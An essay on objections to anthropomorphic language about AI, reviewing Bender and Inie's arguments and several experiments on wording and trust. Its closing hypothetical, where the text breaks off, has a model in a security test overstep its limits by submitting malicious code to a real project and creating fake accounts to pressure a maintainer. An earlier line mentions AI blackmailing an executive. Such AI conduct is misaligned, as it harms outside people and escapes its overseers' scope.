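# The "Probabilistic Automation" Objection to Anthropomorphic Language About AI

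## What the objection says and where it comes from

A writer might say that a restaurant app "understands your dining preferences" or that it "creates a model of your dining inclinations". Both phrases describe the same software processing the same records. But "understands" is a word for what people do, so it suggests that the app grasps what a good dinner is, while "creates a model" describes only a statistical procedure. Several researchers object to words like "understands" in descriptions of artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that such wording is inaccurate, encourages people to rely on software they ought to check, and hides the companies and users responsible for what the software does. Some would also replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation".

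Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote the product texts containing both phrasings for an experiment in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, a paper for the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Nanna Inie, of the IT University of Copenhagen, studies how people interact with technology. Stefania Druga, then at the University of Chicago, works on AI education. Peter Zukerman, a natural language processing scientist, and Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist, were both at the University of Washington. Of the four, Bender had discussed the question publicly the longest. Bender (2024) traces her concern with dehumanizing descriptions of AI partly to a 2020 paper she wrote with Alexander Koller in reaction to widespread claims that language models understand language.

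The authors adopt "probabilistic automation" in a footnote and devote the paper to their experiment, although the title suggests an argument for new vocabulary. They say in the footnote that "artificial intelligence" has no good definition and doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, and that discussion becomes clearer when people talk about automating specific tasks. The invented products in the study all rely on statistical analysis of large datasets, so the authors call them "probabilistic automation". They don't mention human-likeness in this reasoning. Their complaint is about vagueness, and it would apply equally to a vague term with no human connotations.

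Bender (2026) develops that complaint in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article. John McCarthy coined the term in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, and Bender regards it as a marketing term from the start. People now apply it to protein-structure prediction, game playing, machine translation, transcription and matching faces in photographs. She argues that using one name for all of these creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. This criticism applies better to the umbrella term than to a large language model, since one such model can translate, summarize and write code.

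Bender and Inie made the fuller case against human terms in 2026, without Druga. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, a January opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that human terms risk masking limitations that make these systems "fundamentally different from human cognition". With Zukerman they wrote a longer paper for the journal First Monday, *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, which Glessmer (2026) summarizes in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)* as a taxonomy of eight categories with suggested replacements for each. In June Bender and Inie added a practical guide, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

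### What counts as anthropomorphic

Inie and colleagues distinguish anthropomorphization, which is building human-like features into a product or describing it in human words, from anthropomorphism, which is a perceiver attributing human qualities to the system. Either can occur without the other. A journalist can write that a model "thinks" without leading any reader to see it as human-like, and a user can treat a plainly described program as a sympathetic listener. Inie and colleagues hold the product's creator or the text's writer responsible for anthropomorphization.

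The 2024 paper also distinguishes anthropomorphization by design, such as a chatbot's use of "I" and "me", from anthropomorphization by description, such as a news story in which ChatGPT "helps" students. It deals only with description, because journalists, politicians and copy-editors spread the metaphors that shape public perception. However, much of the striking evidence about human-like machines concerns design and does not automatically apply to description. For example, the paper cites an experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and others in which children aged seven to nine tended to repeat the wrong answers that a group of robots gave unanimously to a simple visual task. The children were responding to robots in front of them, and the experiment did not vary how the robots were described.

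From earlier literature the authors drew four categories of human-like description. The table shows each with one of their invented products, in both wordings.

| Category | What the wording does | Human-like version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of a cognizer | Presents the system as thinking, knowing, perceiving or deciding | An investment app "understands current news stories" | It "processes current news stories" |
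| Agency | Presents the system as acting with some intention or independence | A truck "always chooses the most optimal route" | It "is always sent along the most optimal route" |
| Biological metaphors | Describes computation in terms of a living body | A legal program has a "brain, whose digital neurons digest all data" | It has a "CPU, whose algorithms process all data" |
| Properties of a communicator | Presents the system as a party to a conversation | A language app "tells you about the accuracy" of your speech | It "indicates the accuracy" of your speech |

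Words for mental failure also count as cognizer words. Bender and Inie include "ignore", reasoning that only something able to pay attention can ignore anything. Agency is harder to mark off. Machines actively process many things without anyone crediting them with human abilities, so the 2024 authors count a verb as agentive only if it implies some intention or independence. This test leaves a lot to judgement. Their list includes "collect" and "monitor", but a sceptic could reasonably say that a rain gauge collects and a smoke alarm monitors.

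To avoid relying only on intuition, the study checked cognizer and communicator words against FrameNet, a database that describes English words by the "frames", or typical situations, they call up and the roles in each situation. The verb "imagine" expresses the Awareness frame, whose roles include a Cognizer (whoever has the thought) and a Content (what the thought is). If a verb has a Cognizer role, the next step is to see what fills it in the sentence. One of the study's texts describes a shopping app that "can imagine monthly meal plans". The app fills the Cognizer role, so the sentence attributes cognition to software. The rewritten text uses "produce", which doesn't imply a thinker. The study checked words related to a Communicator frame in the same way. This makes the sorting less arbitrary, but showing that a sentence describes the app as a thinker doesn't settle whether the app can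 think.

The categories overlap because a single verb can fall into several of them. Saying that a computer "decides" presents it as both an agent and a cognizer, and saying that a machine "sees" attributes both an organ and perception to it. Rewriting a phrase to remove one category can therefore leave others in place. For example, a budgeting app that "identifies" ways to save money in one text "provides suggestions" in the rewritten version. The app is no longer described as thinking, but it is still described as acting, as the authors acknowledge. The same is true of the restaurant app that "creates a model." The authors also did not expect the four categories to catch everything. Three of the authors separately annotated a sample text to gauge the coverage, and discussed the results before the team wrote its product descriptions.

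### The risks

Inie and colleagues list three risks, all taken from earlier work. The most direct is misplaced trust, which leads to over-reliance. A reader who believes that a program understands medicine may depend on it for a diagnosis. Much of the research on anthropomorphism and technology treats higher trust as a goal, and Inie and colleagues remark that it is risky to seek trust instead of trustworthiness. The second risk is that people overestimate a system's untested abilities. Someone sees a system recognize patterns well and infers that it will do equally well at ethical judgement, which nobody has demonstrated. The third risk is blurred accountability, because once people perceive a system as an autonomous agent, it becomes harder to settle who is responsible for its errors.

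Wording can obscure who is accountable even when nobody overrates the software. Bender and Inie give the example "AI systems need more and more power every year", which exaggerates no ability but leaves out the people who decide to build and run the systems. An experiment on trust would not detect that omission, so its result, whichever way it goes, settles only part of the matter. There was little direct evidence on accountability when the 2024 paper appeared. The paper cites research in which people showed some awareness of the danger of shifting blame onto technology, and it describes the dynamics as poorly understood.

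Glessmer says the First Monday paper also identifies a risk that harm falls unevenly on different populations. Bender and Inie support a similar point with a 2025 article on AI literacy, which found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it and more likely to see it as magical. That finding identifies who might be most exposed to misleading wording, but it does not show that the wording causes these attitudes.

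### Earlier versions of the complaint

The worry dates from 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about AI researchers who named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A programmer might call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The computer would run the same instructions under any name, but the label suggests to human readers that the hard problem is solved. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics", and thought a researcher who used one "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". Melanie Mitchell later used the phrase for one of the fallacies in her paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, as the web note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

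McDermott accused the researcher only "until proven innocent", so a program might one day earn the name, and better performance could count as evidence that it had. Bender and Inie quote him as a forerunner but go further, holding that even flawless execution of a task that people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent.

Emily Tucker's *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022) extended the complaint from research to public life. Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, announced that the centre would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". She argued that companies had spread these terms through marketing, and that the terms had replaced descriptions an ordinary person could follow. She cited research by the FrameWorks Institute, which she read as showing that members of the public do not know what AI is and assume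 it is smarter than they are. Her staff would instead describe the specific technology, state what corporate or government secrecy kept them from knowing, name the companies involved, and attribute agency only to people. For example, "employers are using AI to analyze workers' emotions" becomes a sentence about software "advertised as having the ability to label workers' emotions". The revision is longer, but it no longer implies that the software can do this. Most of the improvement comes from the added facts about who is selling what, which a writer could include while still using the word "AI".

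Much of the objection's vocabulary comes from Francis Hunger's *Unhype Artificial 'Intelligence'!* (2023). Hunger objects to active verbs because "AI does this and that" presents a technical and social system as a consciously acting entity. He also argues that machines do not learn, since learning requires consciousness and a self. His substitutes include "automated pattern recognition", "machine conditioning" and "weighted network", and the last two reappear in the 2024 experiment's product texts. To show how much wording matters, he asks readers to imagine the headline "Can statistics be creative?" and expects them to shake their heads. The example suggests that changing a noun can change how plausible a question sounds. But it gives no reason to think that "statistics" produces the more accurate reaction, because a dull name can lead people to underrate a system, just as a flattering one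 can lead them to overrate it.

### Three separable claims

The objection contains three claims, though these writers usually present it as a single argument. The first is that human terms are false when applied to these systems. The second is that such terms change what people believe about the systems and how much they trust them. The third is that better terms are available. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence and could be true without the others.

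Deroy (2023) comes close to this separation in *The Ethics of Terminology*, a philosophical article on the official phrase "trustworthy AI", by considering two defences separately. The first is that a word is appropriate if and only if AI systems really have the property it names. The second is that officials may use categories familiar to the public, as when they leave wine out of "drugs" although it is an addictive substance. Deroy finds both defences weak for "trustworthy", the first because philosophers and scientists do not agree on what AI is, and the second because it depends on overstating the evidence about what non-experts believe.

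A statement can be false without misleading anyone. Commenting on the advice to call AI "good for" a task instead of "good at" it, Downes (2026) points out that people use human language about pets, appliances and the weather, and asks, "Are we really fooled?" When a driver says that the car does not want to start, the statement is false, but no passenger concludes that the car has wishes.

A true statement can also mislead. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni explain how in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), whose abstract appeared on Language Log. They argue that terms such as "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent" carry both a narrow technical definition and a broader human association. If an engineer defines "learning" as adjusting a model's parameters to reduce error, then "the model learns" is true by definition, but a reader who doesn't know that definition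 may picture a human student.

Whether better words exist is a separate question from whether a human term is false or misleading. "Automatic transcription" is more informative than "AI", even if "AI" is harmless. A human term could also be both false and misleading even if every substitute would confuse readers. Bender and Inie concede that technical descriptions are not meaningful to the average user, but they hold that journalists and researchers must keep looking for clear alternatives.

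The recommendation to change vocabulary depends on having usable replacements and at least one further reason to adopt them. A scientist who wants no false sentences in a journal article can accept it without evidence about readers, but a newspaper editor worried about harm needs evidence that the wording changes what readers believe or do. The 2024 experiment found no overall effect of human-like wording on trust, which weakens the editor's reason but not the scientist's.

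## Does human-like wording make people trust AI more?

To find out, Inie and colleagues asked 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK, to choose between invented products. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw eight pairs of products, and the two products in a pair did a similar job. Every product had two sales pitches of under 80 words, one containing four or five human-like expressions and one with those expressions replaced. In each pair, one randomly chosen product appeared with its human-like pitch and the other with its plain pitch.

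The participant then had to pick one of the two. Some products are more appealing than others however they are described, but random assignment means that each is described in human terms about as often as the others. If wording makes no difference, people should therefore choose the human-worded product about half the time.

One of the products was Cameron, an email app. In the human-like version, it is "powered by artificial intelligence and machine learning", "interprets" incoming messages, "suggests answers" and "recognizes tasks and deadlines". In the other version, it is "powered by automatic pattern matching and machine conditioning", "classifies" messages, "synthesizes answers" and "assigns labels to tasks and deadlines". The second version is less human-like but also less familiar, since few readers will have met the phrase "machine conditioning".

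The researchers asked about two kinds of trust. For personal trust, participants chose the system they would be more likely to trust as a user. For general trust, they chose the one they thought would give its users better output. In the first study, 333 people answered both questions. In the second, 307 people answered only the personal question and 314 only the general one, so that neither answer could influence the other. The second study also paired each category of human-like wording with different products.

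On personal trust, people chose the human-worded product 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or 51.0% against 49.0%. A chi-squared test of whether the counts differ from an even split gives 2.13 (p = .14). If wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven. On general trust, the counts were 2,529 and 2,439. The paper reports p = .09, but a chi-squared of 1.63 with one degree of freedom gives about .20, so the result is further from significance than the paper reports.

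A share of 51.0% means that people choose a product about two percentage points more often when it has the human-like wording than when its rival does. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of about five. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats one person's eight choices as if eight different people had made them.

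### Where wording seemed to matter

The results behind the average vary somewhat between products. The table gives the share of personal-trust choices that went to the human-worded product, calculated from Inie and colleagues' published counts.

| Product pair | First study | Second study | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 57.3% | 54.2% | 55.8% |
| Personal assistants | 55.8% | 55.7% | 55.8% |
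| Driverless vehicles | 51.6% | 48.9% | 50.2% |
| Drones | 43.0% | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| Legal recommendations | 47.0% | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| Online health diagnosis | 48.1% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| Tutors | 52.3% | 46.9% | 49.7% |
| Assisted shopping | 50.9% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
| All pairs | 50.8% | 51.3% | 51.0% |

On personal trust, people favoured the human wording for recommender systems (a restaurant app and a stock-picking app) and for personal assistants (a budgeting app and Cameron), with p = .004 for each. These two results are the most likely to reflect a real effect. Each person made only one personal-trust choice per pair, so repeated choices don't affect them, and both remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight pairs. They narrowly miss significance if the correction also covers the eight tests of general trust. When asked about general trust, people chose the human-worded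 assistants only slightly more often, 316 times to 305.

People still leaned towards human-like wording for the same products when the type of wording changed. In the first study, both pairs of products had cognizer words such as "understands", and people chose the human-like version 56.5% of the time. In the second study, those products had agentive wording and people still leaned towards it, but they chose cognizer words, now used for tutors and shopping apps, only 49.8% of the time. It is hard to say what sets the four favoured apps apart, because the shopping apps also work from a user's tastes, yet wording made almost no difference for them.

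Inie and colleagues report another exception in the legal pair. People seemed to prefer Judy, a program for juries, when it was described in plain terms, and its rival JurisDecide when it was described in human terms (p = .003). Most of this difference arose because 346 people saw plain Judy beside human-worded JurisDecide, while only 274 saw the opposite combination. Of the people who saw Judy described in plain terms, 50.0% chose it, compared with 46.7% of those who saw it described in human terms, a gap that chance easily explains.

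Unequal groups also affect the test across all 16 products, which the paper uses to support its conclusion that the type of product matters more than human-like wording alone. Counting by pair avoids this problem, and the differences among the eight pairs are still larger than chance would usually produce (chi-squared of about 19.6 with seven degrees of freedom, p < .01). So there is good reason to think wording matters more for some products than for others, though the researchers had not predicted which ones.

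Age is a weaker exception. In the paper's table of 30 tests, which cover five personal characteristics, only age reaches significance, once in the second study and once in the combined data, which include the second study. Thirty tests would produce one or two such results by chance. The most striking figure is for people aged 61 to 65, who chose the human wording 67.5% of the time on personal trust. But that figure comes from 120 choices by about 15 people, and people aged 66 and over chose the human wording 47.5% of the time.

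### What the forced choice could miss

The "human" and "plain" versions of a product differed less than those labels suggest, because the researchers removed only the category of wording under test. Both pitches for HaulIT, a driverless truck, contain the phrase "never gets tired or distracted", which is as human as any in the study. If one such phrase is enough to raise trust, both pitches would raise it and the comparison would not detect the effect.

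The forced choice also shows only which of two products people prefer, not how much they trust either. Many participants wrote that they distrusted both and had picked the one likely to do less damage. One explained, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people." This person's choice counts the same as that of someone who would happily use both vehicles. Participants also read the human-like and plain pitches side by side, so if human-like wording made them more trusting of AI in general, it could raise their trust in both products and leave the choice unchanged.

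Participants' comments suggest that they relied heavily on what they already believed. One chose a driverless bus because "there is both a person driving it and an AI in it", although the pitch mentioned no driver. Others judged the prose, and one found a plainly worded pitch for a drone "more engaging". With so many other reasons behind people's choices, a small effect of wording would be hard to detect.

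### Longer texts and broader opinions

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoided several of these problems. They gave each participant one packet, either human-worded or plain, of seven to eight pages edited from three published articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. The human-worded packets used verbs associated with people and presented AI systems as acting on their own. The researchers made the plain packets by replacing those verbs or rewriting sentences to describe people using the system as a tool. For example, the statement that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in one human-worded packet refers instead to "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version.

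The participants lived in the United States and had no background in computer science. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who missed more than two of nine comprehension questions, which left 815 of 900. Participants answered questions before and after reading, which yielded 13 outcomes. The outcomes covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will match or replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The study did not measure trust in a particular product, so it is mainly relevant to the wider claim that human terms change what people believe about AI.

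For each outcome, the researchers took the average change among readers of the human-worded packets and subtracted the average change among readers of the plain ones. They then calculated a Bayes factor, which shows how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another:

BF₀₁ = p(data | no effect) / p(data | some effect)

The "no effect" hypothesis is that the true difference is exactly zero, and the "some effect" hypothesis is that it comes from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width the researchers must choose. A factor of 5 means the data are five times as probable if wording has no effect as if it has some. Such a factor can be evidence that there is no effect, which a non-significant p-value cannot be. Hou and colleagues treat factors up to 3 as inconclusive or weak, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong.

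With both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The exception was whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years, where the factor was an inconclusive 1.8. When the technologies were considered separately, the results favoured no effect on seven outcomes for language models and ten for recommendation systems, and were inconclusive on the rest. For example, opinions of AI's effect on society rose by 0.13 points on a five-point scale after either version of the language-model packet.

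Results like these could also come from a questionnaire too insensitive to register any change. To rule this out, Hou and colleagues had another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The questionnaire can therefore detect changes in opinion after a single reading session. The researchers suggest that a text's substance matters more than its style. This is plausible, but the alarming articles also contain plenty of agentive language, since they describe AI systems seeking power and blackmailing an executive.

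Hou and colleagues' data are evidence against a large immediate effect, but much weaker evidence against a small one. For questions on a five-point scale, the researchers set the width of the bell curve at half a point. This implies a typical effect of about 0.4 points, as large as the drop in opinion that the alarming articles caused. Few people would expect a change of verbs to affect opinion as much as three articles about catastrophe. When the researchers halved the width, the number of comparisons favouring no effect fell from 17 of 26 to 5, and most of the others became inconclusive.

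The study also provides some direct evidence on accountability. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies. The wording of the background packets they had read earlier made no apparent difference to any of the three rankings, with factors between 6.4 and 7.3. But everyone read the same descriptions of the harms, which themselves presented the AI as the one acting ("the chatbot gives incorrect information"). The study therefore did not test whether people blame an insurer less when they read "the algorithm rejected her claim" than when they read "the insurer rejected her claim".

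Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that the alarming articles increased this count, but the Bayes factor is 2.67, which is weak by the thresholds in their appendix. The two pictures also differed, which could account for some of the change. For the language-model packets, there was strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 18) that human-like wording did not affect how people wrote.

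### Changing the label

Some experiments change only what the system is called and keep the rest of the description the same. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, found that the label had effects. In a study of 397 people, "artificial intelligence" seemed more human-like than most of the nine other labels tested. In a second study, 622 people read about a decision made by a manager or by a system under one of six labels. For evaluating employees' work, they trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". Their trust in an "automated system", the closest label to "probabilistic automation", did not differ significantly from their trust in "artificial intelligence".

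So labels can change trust, but here the more human-like term did not lead to more trust. The direction of the effect also depended on the task. Of the six labels, people put the most trust in a system called a "sophisticated statistical model" for evaluating employees, and the least for assigning maintenance work.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), Dorsch and Deroy tested the word "trustworthy", which Deroy had earlier criticized on philosophical grounds. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then described three driving scenarios. The label did not significantly affect blame, accountability or confidence in using the system. People who read the "trustworthy" guidelines agreed more that automotive AI cares about people's well-being (p = .003), and slightly more that it would be easy to learn to use. However,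 the guidelines they read stated that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, which may have suggested the answer about well-being.

People's trust in AI often depends more on what it is used for than on how it is described. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) had 280 Italians read a history of AI, a technical account of its abilities or a recipe for tiramisu. Neither group that read about AI trusted it significantly more than the group that read the recipe. But participants trusted AI more for insurance and medicine than for personal relationships. The texts differed in content as well as tone, so the study is only indirect evidence about the effect of human-like wording.

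### From wording to trust in two steps

The worry about misplaced trust assumes that human-like wording makes people see a system as more human, and that this makes them trust it more. Inie and colleagues measured only readers' final choice, so their result cannot show whether the wording failed to make the products seem more human, or did make them seem more human but didn't increase trust.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested whether a system's design changes how human-like it seems and how much people trust it. In the experiment, 2,165 American adults put 20 set questions to a simulated language model, which answered in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Adding a voice made the system seem more human-like and its answers seem more accurate, but did not raise ratings of its overall trustworthiness. Saying "I" did not make the system seem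 more human-like, but it made answers about medications seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate.

Yet people who saw the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy, and the correlation was strong. Seeing a machine as human-like may create trust, or people who already trust a machine may be more likely to see it as human-like. Langer and colleagues' results count against any simple version of the first explanation, because the term "artificial intelligence" scored high on human-likeness but comparatively low on trust.

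### What the null results leave open

All these experiments measured reactions within a single session, and all the participants already had some impression of AI. Of the people Hou and colleagues studied, 89% had already used a chatbot, and most must have read or heard human-like descriptions of AI for years. Comparing the two packets shows the effect of a few more pages of such language, but not the effect of years of it, or whether years of plainer language would lead people to different beliefs. A study of these long-term effects would have to control what people read for months.

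None of the experiments measured over-reliance, and people can rely too heavily even on a product they rate as untrustworthy. Inie and colleagues could not have measured over-reliance because the products in their study did not exist. A more direct test would give people a working system, described in different ways, that makes some mistakes, and count how many of the mistakes they catch.

Experiments of this size would miss very small effects. Suppose human-like wording led one reader in a hundred to follow a chatbot's bad medical advice. A study of a thousand people would probably not detect this, but a newspaper with ten million readers would mislead 100,000 of them. Hou and colleagues make the same general point about large audiences. This is a reason to run bigger studies, but it isn't evidence that the effect exists, and the results on labels suggest that human-like wording could as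 easily reduce trust as increase it.

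## The replacement vocabulary and its costs

*De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, a First Monday paper by Inie, Zukerman and Bender, sorts human-like wording about AI into eight categories and suggests how to rewrite it. The paper draws on scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts. The four categories from the 2024 experiment all reappear in some form, and the new ones cover products of cognition, emotions, human roles, and names and pronouns. The table is based on Glessmer's summary of the paper.

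| Category | Typical wording | Advice or example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | "intelligent", "learning" | Describe an algorithm performing operations: "speech recognition" becomes "automatic transcription", and "image recognition" becomes "image labeling" |
| Products of cognition | "skills", "capabilities" | "The model shows bias" becomes "the model reflects bias" |
| Emotion | "struggling", "caring" | Leave the word out |
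| Communication | "answering", "explaining" | "Answer" becomes "output" |
| Agent | "helping", "facilitating" | Make people the subject or choose a less agentive verb: "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT" |
| Human role | "tutor", "assistant" | Describe a tool or product that people use |
| Names and pronouns | "who" | "Who's right?" becomes "is the machine output correct?" |
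| Biological metaphor | "seeing", "consuming" | "The model consumes data" becomes "data is used in setting model weights" |

Some of these changes help more than others. "Automatic transcription" makes clear that speech goes in and text comes out, which "speech recognition" does not. Changing "model mistakes" to "model errors", as the paper also suggests, will make little difference to most readers, who use the two words interchangeably. "Reflects bias" suggests that the bias came from somewhere else, usually the data. That is often right, but if a hiring program disadvantages a group because its developers chose a bad cut-off score, the phrase implies the wrong cause. "Data is used in setting model weights" removes the eating metaphor but doesn't name the company that collected the data and set the weights.

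In a passage of the June guide reposted as *Buttondown on How to talk about AI*, Bender and Inie argue that role words such as "tutor" and "co-creator" hide the ways software falls short of a person in that role, and devalue the person's work. They also think such words describe what a developer "might wish they could develop". This extends McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics to product names. Glessmer prefers "AI products" to "AI tools", as a reminder that companies sell them for profit. "Tool" is also a metaphor, since some current software carries out long series of steps with nobody directing each one, whereas a hammer does nothing until somebody swings it.

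### Saying what people use a system for

In their January essay, Bender and Inie recommend describing a system by what people use it to do, often naming its input and output. They think a writer should ask who is using the model and for what, so they prefer "good for" to "good at", which suggests that the model has skills. The difference can matter, although Downes calls it small. A program may be good at producing school essays and still not be good for a pupil who needs to learn to write.

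"Good for" suits safety testing less well, because testers want to know what a model can do even when nobody has a use for it. They want to know whether it can break into a network, for example, even if no customer wants that done. Bender and Inie prefer to talk about functions that serve people's purposes rather than a system's "capabilities", but that wording would leave out some of the abilities that worry testers.

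Bender's *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025) gives scientists similar advice. A University of Washington article had reported that a professor was using AI to improve hearing aids. Bender gathered from the details that the work involved statistical modelling of sounds, amplification settings and users' feedback. She worries that readers who learn that "AI" can adjust hearing aids will more easily believe that "AI" can rewrite the US Social Security Administration's software, as Elon Musk's government cost-cutting team reportedly planned. The more specific description would discourage that inference, because few people would expect a model of amplification settings to write code. Bender doesn't test how readers reason, but the specific description is more informative either way.

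Specialists also commonly use human terms. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025), Shardlow, Williams and colleagues studied how often these terms appear in research reports on language technology, and warned that they can misrepresent the field's capabilities to other scientists. Hou and colleagues cite that study among several showing that such language recurs in research papers, the media and descriptions for the public.

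The June guide breaks the work of changing vocabulary into noticing human-like words, finding alternatives and getting used to them. Bender and Inie admit that the new phrases may feel awkward, but expect this to fade because people learn patterns of language from one another. According to Glessmer, the First Monday paper recommends replacing established terms even in scientific papers, on the grounds that better ones make a paper's claims "more realistic and clearer". However, a colleague who searches for "speech recognition" is less likely to find a paper on "automatic transcription".

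### Readers who did not recognize AI

A more serious problem appeared in the 2024 experiment, where two participants mistook a renamed technology for a different one and trusted it more as a result. One, who had read that Cameron, an email app, used "automatic pattern matching", doubted that it would catch every urgent message, but wrote of personal data, "I'd trust it more than any AI." The other read the plain pitch for JurisDecide, a legal program, which replaced "neural networks" with "weighted networks", and concluded that the program "doesn't use neural networks" and was therefore probably more accurate.

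Inie and colleagues call this a significant risk. They mention only a few such cases, and because comments were optional, nobody can tell how many other participants made the same error. If many did, their choices would have favoured the plain pitches and could have hidden some of the effect of human-like wording on trust.

These misreadings came from swapping one technical term for another rather than naming a task. A layperson learns no more from "weighted networks" than from "neural networks", and the new term is harder to look up. A writer can avoid the problem by keeping the familiar term and adding an explanation, as in "Cameron uses AI to sort your email by comparing it with past messages". This doesn't replace the word "AI", but it gives readers most of what the authors want them to know.

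### Thermostats and software agents

"Probabilistic automation" also covers very different things, a complaint Bender makes about "AI". One is a heating controller that predicts from past records when a household will want heat. Another is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to work through a task by running commands, browsing websites or sending messages. A reader who knows only that a product is "probabilistic automation" cannot tell which of the two it is.

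The answer in the 2024 footnote is to name the specific task. One program then "sets the heating by predicting when people will be home" and the other "generates and runs commands to find faults in a company's software", which makes them easy to tell apart.

Naming the task is less informative when the task leaves the method open. A request to find faults in software could lead an agent to read a few files, install new programs or write to strangers. The June guide replaces "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". The phrase indicates that the program operates other software, but not how much its users leave to it. It also includes a warning, "unverified", and a word people normally use for a person, "manipulator".

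Alan Chan and colleagues (2023) offer a way to describe the difference in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a FAccT paper. They treat agency as a matter of degree and identify four characteristics that tend to increase it:

- **Underspecification:** people give the system a goal without spelling out how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** the system's outputs affect the world without a person stepping in.
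- **Goal-directedness:** developers design or train the system to achieve a particular objective.
- **Long-term planning:** the system makes a series of decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.

The heating controller affects the house directly and has an objective, but its designers have specified almost everything it can do. An agent with internet access can rate highly on all four. A writer could explain this plainly, for example by saying that the software runs the commands it generates without anyone approving them. So a writer can describe what is distinctive about an agent without using the word, although it takes a sentence or two.

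### Keeping responsible people in view

The strongest reason for making people the subject of a sentence is accountability, which is the reason Bender and Inie give. "The students used ChatGPT" presents the students as the ones acting, and they can answer for a bad result, while "ChatGPT assisted the students" gives that role to software, which can't. With the first wording, the writer also avoids claiming that ChatGPT helped, which they may not know.

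However, the rewritten sentence names the students but leaves out OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In November 2025 the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 accused OpenAI of trying to shift the blame for its chatbot's bad legal and medical advice onto users. Sentences in which only the user acts would serve such an aim, so making a person the subject helps only if the writer picks the right person.

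Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank, deals with this by asking lawmakers to name everyone involved. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a statute or official guidance would state that a particular contractor uses a face-matching algorithm, which a particular developer trained on specified data, with defined match thresholds. Brookings would let systems "classify", "score" and "rank", but would reserve "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects. For example, an insurer's software may score a claim as doubtful, but the insurer decides to reject it.

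The same approach makes rules easier to test. An inspector can tell whether a product has failed if the purchasing contract sets the image conditions, the required performance and the tolerable error rate, but has little to check if the contract only requires the system to "see an apple". Writing contracts this way is good practice even if human verbs don't mislead anyone.

It is less clear that the verbs themselves weaken accountability. Brookings notes that many US state laws already specify who must test, disclose and monitor, and those duties bind a company whatever verbs the law uses for its software. Hou and colleagues found no sign that wording changed whom ordinary readers held responsible, but they did not test legal texts or compare different descriptions of the harm itself.

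Putting people into a sentence can also add a claim. One of Hou and colleagues' human-worded packets described recommender systems as "strongly influencing" what people buy on Amazon. In the plain packet, companies "use them to strongly influence" it. The plain version adds that companies intend this influence. That is easy to believe in Amazon's case, but a writer needs evidence of the intent, and such evidence will not always exist.

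Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to draw attention to how machine-learning systems are not fully under human control, but they emphasize that recognizing this does not absolve people or shift responsibility away from them. People already reason this way about animals. "The dog bit the postman" describes the dog as the one who acts, but people can still hold its owner responsible.

The comparison works because people know that dogs have owners. Someone who reads that "the algorithm rejected her claim" may not know which company ran the algorithm. The writer ought to name the insurer, but can do so without changing the verb. Agentive wording can also strengthen the case against an owner, because someone who lets a dog run loose knowing that it bites is more to blame than someone who had no warning.

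### A test that reaches a real project

A hypothetical security test shows how each vocabulary works in a difficult case. Suppose a government institute tests an AI company's model by asking it to break into a practice network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The model instead submits malicious code to a real software project, which nobody at the institute chose, and creates fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

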